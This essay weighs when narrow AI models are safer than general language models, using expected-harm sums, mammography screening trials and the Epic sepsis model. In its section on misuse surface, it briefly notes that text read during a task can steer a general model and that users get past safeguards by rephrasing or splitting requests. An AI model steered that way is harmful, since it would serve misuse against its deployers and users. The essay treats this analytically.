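# When a narrow specialized AI model is a safer choice than a general one

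## Narrow models, general models and what makes one safer

A narrow model is an AI model that developers train on labelled examples for one task, with a fixed kind of input and a fixed set of outputs. One such model might estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and another might turn a loan application into a credit score. A general model is a large language model that accepts open-ended requests, sometimes with images as well as text, and isn't built for any one task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Hospitals, banks and public bodies now often have a choice between the two, because a general model can attempt most of the jobs for which they used to commission a narrow one. It can often do so zero-shot, meaning that the user gives it no examples of the job.

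Narrow models still dominate some kinds of work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organisations that predict criminal risk or child maltreatment mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. The essay gives safety as a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate during testing all the conditions in which it will be used. Whether this practice is prudent or just habit depends on how narrow and general models work and on what "safer" means.

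### How developers make a narrow model

The usual method is supervised learning. Someone collects past cases and attaches the right answer, called the label, to each one. For example, the cases might be ten thousand photographs of moles, each labeled with its biopsy result. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The UK Government's AI playbook for civil servants (2025) describes how training sets these weights in a neural network. The network produces an output, and the software measures the error and adjusts each weight very slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the network should also work on related cases that were not in the training data. Simpler narrow models, such as logistic regressions, may have only a dozen weights.

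The output is typically a score between 0 and 1, and people have to choose a threshold above which the score leads to action. The developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training, because a model can do well on cases it has seen simply by fitting their quirks.

Such tests often report sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%. If it clears 855 of the 950 healthy people, its specificity is 90%. Even at these rates, most of the 135 people it flags are healthy, because it raises 95 false alarms and catches 40 true cases. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone would catch more of the 50 but also raise more false alarms.

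The AUC (also written AUROC) measures how well a model ranks cases across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

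Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If 100 patients each get a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should fall ill; if 40 do, the model is badly calibrated. Halving every score in the AUC example would leave the ranking and the AUC of 0.83 unchanged, but it would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated. This is acceptable if a clinic uses the scores only to decide who gets a bed first, but not if it tells patients their risk.

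### How a general model reaches an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general model. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it with curated examples and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. The result is a model of what text plausibly follows other text.

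When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Systems sold as "reasoning" models generate intermediate working before the answer. The answer also has no built-in score on which a hospital could set a threshold. A deployer can ask for a probability in the prompt, but has to test whether that number is calibrated.

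Many products fall between narrow and general models. A domain language model is one that a company has adapted to or packaged for a single field, such as medicine, for instance by training it further on that field's documents or images. It covers a narrower subject, but it still takes open questions and writes free text, much as a general model does. In a hybrid system, a general model handles the language while a narrow model or fixed rules make the decision. For example, a chatbot might collect a patient's symptoms in conversation, pass them as a completed form to a fixed formula, and then explain the result in plain words. A buyer has to judge the whole hybrid system, including the step that turns free text into form entries.

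### Safer means lower expected harm

One system is safer than another, in a given deployment, if its expected harm is lower. Expected harm is a sum over the kinds of error the system makes:

$$H = \sum_k f_k \times s_k \times u_k$$

For each kind of error *k*, *f* is how often it happens, *s* is how severe its consequences are, and *u* is the chance that nobody catches it before it does damage. Of the three, accuracy affects only *f*.

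Hospitals have long used a similar calculation. In failure mode and effects analysis, as described in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit*, a team lists what can go wrong at each step of a process and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, detection and severity. By convention, failures that are harder to detect get higher detection scores. In Public Health Wales' *failure modes and effects analysis toolkit*, teams multiply the three scores and start with the failures that have the highest products. The scores are only ranks, so a failure with a product of 200 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a product of 100. Buyers can avoid this problem by using measured frequencies and probabilities where they can get them.

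A more accurate system can be less safe. In an invented example, a hospital sorts 10,000 referral letters a year into urgent and routine. A narrow model gets 96% of them right. It also scores each letter, and a nurse rereads those near the threshold, where the model makes most of its mistakes. A general model gets 98% right and writes a fluent paragraph justifying each decision, which the nurse tends to accept. Calling an urgent letter routine has a severity of 10, and calling a routine letter urgent has a severity of 1.

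| System | Error | Number a year | Severity | Chance uncaught | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Urgent marked routine | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Narrow | Routine marked urgent | 300 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| General | Urgent marked routine | 60 | 10 | 0.7 | 420 |
| General | Routine marked urgent | 140 | 1 | 0.5 | 70 |

The general model makes half as many errors as the narrow one but does about twice the harm, 490 against 230. Which model is safer depends on the share of errors that slip through the hospital's routine, which buyers rarely measure. If the hospital changed its routine so that fewer than about 27% of the general model's missed urgent letters slipped through, the general model would be safer.

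The assumption that people catch fewer of a general model's mistakes is open to question, because a narrow model's output can mislead people too. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice against other evidence, is well documented. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was simulated and gave wrong suggestions on 12 of the last 40 images, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages do not carry over to practice. But each suggestion was only a category with no accompanying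 text, the kind of output a narrow model gives, and it still misled experts.

Fluent text plausibly makes people even less watchful, but this is less firmly established. The same review found no study that tested the idea directly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge language-model answers, found that fluency and the presence of citations can mask factual errors. Difficulty of checking also seems to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to corroborate, and that adding explanations does not reliably help and occasionally raises trust in wrong advice. A long free-text answer generally takes more checking than a yes or no. However, when an answer includes reasons, a careful reader can catch errors in them, such as a misquoted blood result, which isn't possible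 with a bare score.

Some deployers use a second language model to check the first, but this works less well when the two models make the same errors. If the first model errs on 2% of letters and the checker misses 10% of errors overall, only 0.2% of letters should get through with an error, provided the checker does no worse on the first model's errors. If it misses 60% of those errors because it shares them, 1.2% get through, six times as many. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that errors are substantially correlated between language models, and increasingly so as the models become more capable. Its own experiments, on 15 open-weight models judging the same fixed claims, tested reading the models' internal states instead of their written outputs. The errors of that method were at least as correlated, and harder to detect.

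### Four properties that drive the sum

Auditability is how far an outsider can test a system, reproduce an output and establish why the system gave it. A narrow model with frozen weights is normally easy to test and reproduce, since an auditor can run thousands of labelled cases through it and get the same scores again next month. But the UK Government's playbook warns that with some deep networks it is hard to trace how an input led to an output. General models can also be hard to reproduce. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of language models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on another run, an inconsistency that a single test could not have shown. Auditors of general models also usually know little about the training data, because developers disclose little of it.

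A failure mode is a characteristic way that a model goes wrong, including how visible the error is. A narrow classifier has few failure modes. It can miss a case or raise a false alarm, and a tester can count both. A general model can make the same errors, and it can also omit a caveat, misread the question or hallucinate, which means producing a statement that its sources or the facts do not support. Hallucinations occur because the model generates likely continuations of text, which need not be true. Users also can't assume that easy questions are safe. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that models did better on questions people find easy, but that even the larger and more instructable models had no range of easy questions they answered reliably. Those models are now old, but in early 2026 the *International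 AI Safety Report* still described a "jagged" profile, with models succeeding on hard benchmarks while failing some basic tasks.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train or test a model. Many narrow models have no way to flag such an input. A mole classifier with two outputs, benign and malignant, will divide its probability between the two even if the photograph shows a shoe. A general model can reply that the picture shows a shoe, though it can also invent an answer. The data a model receives in use can also change as a whole from the data it was trained on, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or a recession changes who applies for loans. This is called dataset shift, and a narrow model can keep producing normal-looking scores throughout.

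A system's misuse surface is the set of ways users or outsiders can make it do something harmful or unintended. Someone abusing a credit-scoring model can falsify the application, tamper with the training data or craft an input that exploits a quirk of the formula, and the worst result is a wrong score. A general model accepts any text and can produce almost anything, and text it reads during a task can steer it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers have made it harder to extract harmful outputs, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Connecting the model to email or payment systems adds more ways to misuse it.

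### The argument from scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the broadest case for narrow systems in a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of a machine that can do any intellectual task. Most of the paper is intellectual history, but one argument is relevant to a hospital buying an AI system. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that nobody can appropriately test undefined systems for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, reports that they also consider current systems, including products already on sale, "unscoped and thus unsafe".

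The argument is that a safety test samples from the situations in which people will use a system and checks what happens, so the tester needs to know what those situations are. Engineers can test a bridge against its rated load and a mole classifier on moles, but a system advertised for any task has no list of situations to sample from, so no set of passed tests can support the claim that it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. AGI is also an unclear goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what AGI is.

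The argument is strong against a developer's claim that a general model is safe in itself, but weaker when a buyer uses the model for only one task. A hospital that gives a general model only referral letters and accepts only "urgent" or "routine" as output has limited the deployment's scope, and it can build a held-out test just as it would for a narrow model. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* finds that a general system's performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The scope also tends to widen, since staff who discover that the model can draft replies may well start using it for that.

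Another objection to the argument from scope is that a general model's broader training leaves it with fewer unfamiliar cases. This matters because real deployments involve cases that nobody anticipated in the specification. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that pre-training on very varied material helps a model make sense of new inputs in context. For example, a classifier trained on tidy English referral letters may fail on one with a misspelt drug name or half a page of Polish, while a general model may handle it without trouble.

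A general model's range also has limits, however, and they are hard to see from outside. General models perform less well in languages that are rare in their training data. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, compared an unconstrained language-model workflow with one that had human checkpoints. The checkpoints improved reliability most on a historical population panel that seldom appears in the published literature and follows unusual data conventions, and less on well-known health datasets. This fits the idea that a general model is weakest where it had the least training data, though the study did not directly measure how much the datasets differed from the training data. Hospital records that use an unusual local coding system resemble that panel, so a general model may be less reliable on them too.

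### The argument from interpretability

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using interpretable models instead of black boxes when the stakes are high. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is one whose form people constrain so that they can follow the calculation itself.

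Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found the list by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

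Small models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error about 73% of the time. A judge can also easily see that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin rejects the common compromise of adding a second model to explain a black box. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box redundant, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it in a tenth of cases. The same doubt applies to the reasons a general model writes out for its answers, because they may not describe the computation behind those answers. Rudin suggests a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

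Rudin's argument supports only narrow models that are interpretable. COMPAS is also narrow, as are most of the opaque image networks sold to hospitals, but her argument does not support using them. It is most convincing for tabular data. She believes developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but the three-rule list has no obvious counterpart for free text. Her argument also assumes that the interpretable model is as accurate as the alternative. That needs to be tested again for each task, because she wrote before general models were serious competitors.

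Rudin's paper also contains good evidence for the main reply to both arguments, that a narrow model can be confidently wrong outside the conditions it was built for. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed users air-quality estimates from a proprietary machine-learning model. The model rated the air as good and ideal for outdoor activity while other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was using the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than anything in the patient's chest. Such a network can do well on held-out images from the same hospital but lose accuracy at one that labels its X-rays differently. Rudin blames opacity for both failures and thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the second. But the narrow scope protected no one in either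 case, because neither model had a check on whether its input still belonged to the task. Ordinary supervised training does not supply such a check, though developers can add one.

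## Reading mammograms in breast cancer screening

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images, as is standard in European programmes, and either clear her or recall her for more tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on healthy breasts, and many countries have too few radiologists. The task suits a narrow model because the images have a standard format and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether a reading was right, so developers can collect many labelled examples.

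### How the Swedish trial used its software

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, led from Lund University, tested whether a narrow model could take over some of this reading. The model was Transpara 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), it was trained and validated on more than 200,000 past examinations.

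*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which readers see from the start. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas and rates each from 1 to 98. Radiologists first read the images with these marks hidden, then turn them on before deciding. About 1% of examinations, those with the highest risk, carry an extra flag, and readers in the trial were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readers could also refer a hard case to a meeting of two radiologists.

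The software only determines how many people read the images and suggests where they should look again, so it never clears or recalls anyone. The 342 examinations it failed to process got the ordinary double reading.

The scale is calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. A clinic can track this share from month to month, and a sudden change would suggest dataset shift. This check is crude because the share could stay the same while the software missed more cancers.

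Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Only 172 women opted out. Sixteen radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

### More cancers found, and what non-inferiority means

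| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and almost no more false alarms. But finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because a programme can find more slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone while still missing the dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These cancers tend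 to be aggressive.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading…* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the trial's result. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new procedure was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the procedure passed, but narrowly. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

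Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The count is correct, but a difference of 82 against 93 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), so the result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Non-inferiority is still a useful finding because the new procedure nearly halves the reading work, and the trial makes it unlikely that this leads to many more missed cancers.

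The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers beyond those 11 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms.

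Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of low-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which add most to overdiagnosis, did not rise. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers found at screening (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. These numbers are too small to show that the software is weak at detecting this type, but a rise in the total number of cancers found could hide such a weakness.

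MASAI used one software product and one make of X-ray machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Results from elsewhere are mostly similar. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens when it introduced AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls did not increase. Neither the Danish nor the German comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the readers may explain part of the gains.

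### General models on the same kind of image

In *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-5 read mammograms in August 2025 (VQA stands for visual question answering). They gave it one image at a time with a multiple-choice question and no examples, and asked it to reason step by step before picking an answer. On a public collection of scanned film mammograms, it detected cancer with a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 52.3%. Other studies estimate that human readers reach 86.9% and 88.9%, respectively.

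GPT-5 did much better than the older GPT-4o, which had a sensitivity of 33.3% on the same collection. But on another of the four collections, GPT-5 correctly classified 35.0% of images as benign or malignant, fewer than random guessing would. Narrow models had scored between 71% and 91% on this task across the four collections, although their developers had used different test samples. GPT-5's written reasons were also unreliable. In one example that Li and colleagues list as correct, the model wrote that the image looked like normal tissue, then answered that it suggested cancer.

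A specificity of 52.3% is far worse in screening than it may sound, because nearly everyone is healthy. Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. At GPT-5's rates, the model would find 60 × 0.635, or about 38, of the cancers. It would also flag 9,940 × 0.477, or about 4,740, of the healthy women. The same sum for other readers gives these figures:

| Reader | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | Share of flagged women with cancer |
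|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 38 | 22 | 4,740 | 0.8% |
| Human readers, as estimated in Li and colleagues | 52 | 8 | 1,100 | 4.5% |
| MASAI, standard double reading | 44 | 16 | 150 | 23% |
| MASAI, radiologists with AI | 48 | 12 | 150 | 24% |

A clinic that relied on GPT-5 would have to call back about 126 women for each cancer it found. Calling back the same number of women at random would find about 29 of the 60 cancers, so using the model to read the images finds only about nine more.

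Later models have different error rates, but the tests do not yet show that any could screen alone. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, March 2026) tested the model on 100 examinations from several Saudi cities. Doctors had referred all 100 women for a biopsy, which found cancer in 61. ChatGPT caught 58 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 95.1%, while the radiologists had caught 50 in their original reports, or 82.0%. But ChatGPT also flagged 35 of the 39 women without cancer, giving it a specificity of 10.3%, compared with 56.4% for the radiologists.

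The high sensitivity means little because the model called 93 of the 100 examinations suspicious. Its accuracy was 62%, while answering "cancer" every time would have given 61%. It failed to identify the correct breast in 24 of the 61 women with cancer. Alarifi and colleagues suggest using such a model to put urgent cases first, but this would not help much if it marked 93% of cases as urgent.

*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, September 2026), the newest test, compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark with three radiologists on images from 179 women. The models were the latest available early that year. They gave each breast a probability of cancer from 0 to 100, which the researchers used to calculate AUCs. On ordinary mammograms, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.656 to 0.728 and the radiologists' from 0.805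 to 0.883.

The gap narrowed when the researchers gave the models an outline of the lesion. The AUCs rose to between 0.759 and 0.874, and the best two models, Muse Spark and Sonnet 4.6, did not differ significantly from the radiologists, who had no outlines. This is progress in judging lesions, but much of the difficulty in screening is finding them, and here a person had already done that. A narrow detector could perhaps supply the outlines automatically, but the study did not test such a hybrid system. The outlines didn't help every model. With them, Gemini recommended a biopsy for 214 of the 215 breasts, including 83 of the 84 that did not need one by the reference standard.

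Ardakani and colleagues ran each model only once per case, so they could not measure how often an answer would change on a repeat run. The images came from a public dataset that may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated their scores. The researchers also used compressed image files, which may have hidden fine detail and lowered the scores.

### Why these results are not a direct comparison

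MASAI and the chatbot studies tested different things. MASAI tested radiologists working with software in routine screening and followed the women for at least two years. Li and colleagues tested a model working alone on research images, with one view per question and a sample balanced between the possible answers. A radiologist using GPT-5 would recall far fewer healthy women than GPT-5 alone. The Saudi figures are even harder to apply to screening, because every woman without cancer in that study had images suspicious enough to lead to a biopsy. ChatGPT-5.2 might clear a larger share of women whose images look plainly normal.

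One trial of narrow software removes part of this mismatch. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's examinations. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's test for non-inferiority. AI with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many. Narrow software has therefore done well in an actual screening population even without a radiologist to correct it, but none of the three tests of general models was done in such a population.

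A fair comparison would run a narrow and a general model on the same consecutive screening examinations, set both to recall the same number of women, and count the cancers each missed. Until someone does this, a screening programme has good reason to choose the narrow system, because researchers have tested it in the role it would fill and nothing in the smaller studies suggests that a general model would match it. That could change quickly, because general models are improving at reading medical images.

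The speed at which general models are improving is clearer for other kinds of scan. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five general models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans in August 2025. GPT-5 scored highest of the models at 30%, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports a similar rise, from 45% for a GPT-4 model released in November 2023 to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and board level for Gemini 3 Pro.

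But exam scores can overstate how well a model reads images. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than without them, so it was answering mostly from the text of the questions. A screening mammogram comes with no such text. General models also have trouble recognising when they are likely to be wrong. In a second version of the RadLE test, models rate their own confidence, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many gave wrong findings with full confidence. MASAI's procedure depends on a score that separates risky examinations from safe ones, so a model that is equally confident about both could not be used to choose which women need a second reader.

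### Automation bias

MASAI's procedure also depends on radiologists noticing the software's mistakes, and automation bias makes this harder. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on this by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten people who read screening mammograms read a set of cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. In the final set of 60 cases, the tool had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

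On the cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. But on the tool's false alarms, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. The readers seem to have been able to dismiss a wrong mark, but took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small, nearly half of the tool's suggestions were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the size of the drop will not carry over to a clinic.

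A tool that is nearly always right might make readers more likely to accept its errors, since it gives them more reason to trust it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, used simulated AI ratings and made the first ten suggestions correct so that readers would find the product credible before the errors began. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the effect is not limited to AI.

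MASAI's designers hid the software's marks until the end of the reading to make the radiologist search the whole image first. Readers recalled only 38.9% of the examinations with the extra-high-risk flag, so they did not simply obey the software. But the designers deliberately showed them the risk score from the beginning. Hernström and colleagues call this a beneficial bias, because it should make readers more alert when the score is high and less prone to false alarms when it is low.

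When the software wrongly scores a cancer as 3, the same design removes the second reader and leads the remaining one to expect a normal image. The interval cancer rate includes cancers missed this way that were diagnosed before the next round, so the trial's main result covers much of this risk, at least for its own radiologists over one round of screening.

Years of using AI might erode mammogram readers' own skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel called adenomas. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. If mammogram readers did lose skill, the ordinary double reading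 that MASAI used when its software failed would become a weaker safeguard.

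## Warning of sepsis in hospital patients

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. Hospital records are far less uniform than mammograms, because their contents depend on which tests someone chose to order. Doctors also have no equivalent of a biopsy to settle afterwards who had sepsis and when it began.

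The most widely installed warning system comes from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals used in 2021. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was a simple, narrow model called a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a risk score. Training discourages large weights so that the formula does not fit quirks in the training data. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

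### The 2021 test at Michigan

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the main results. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

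The model issued alerts during about 6,900 hospital stays, only about 840 of which involved sepsis. It missed about 1,700 other cases of sepsis. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. They would also have known about most of the correctly flagged cases already. Only 183 of those patients, about 7% of everyone with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics.

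Epic cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the model was useful, Jercich reports. Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and it could not have changed the AUC.

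The labels explain more of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official US ones and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

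The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65, though results differed greatly between hospitals.

### Inputs that reflect what doctors already suspect

A second Michigan study showed how much the timing of a score matters. The hospital's software had already stored the model's scores for 77,000 adults, so the researchers could check them against later diagnoses without running the model again. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports these AUCs:

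| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. Once that order or a prescription for antibiotics is in the record, a model's ranking of patients can look excellent because it reflects the doctor's suspicion. The doctor then learns nothing new from the alert. Before the blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did little better than guessing.

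Less obvious inputs, such as the time of a blood test, can also reflect doctors' judgement. Staff usually draw blood early in the morning for the ward round, so a sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that the time of a test order sometimes predicts death better than the test result does. Removing antibiotics from a model's inputs would therefore not fully remove the doctors' judgement from its scores.

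### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Epic also replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own records.

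The largest test of this version covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. It therefore depends much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

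False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If every alert is counted separately, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

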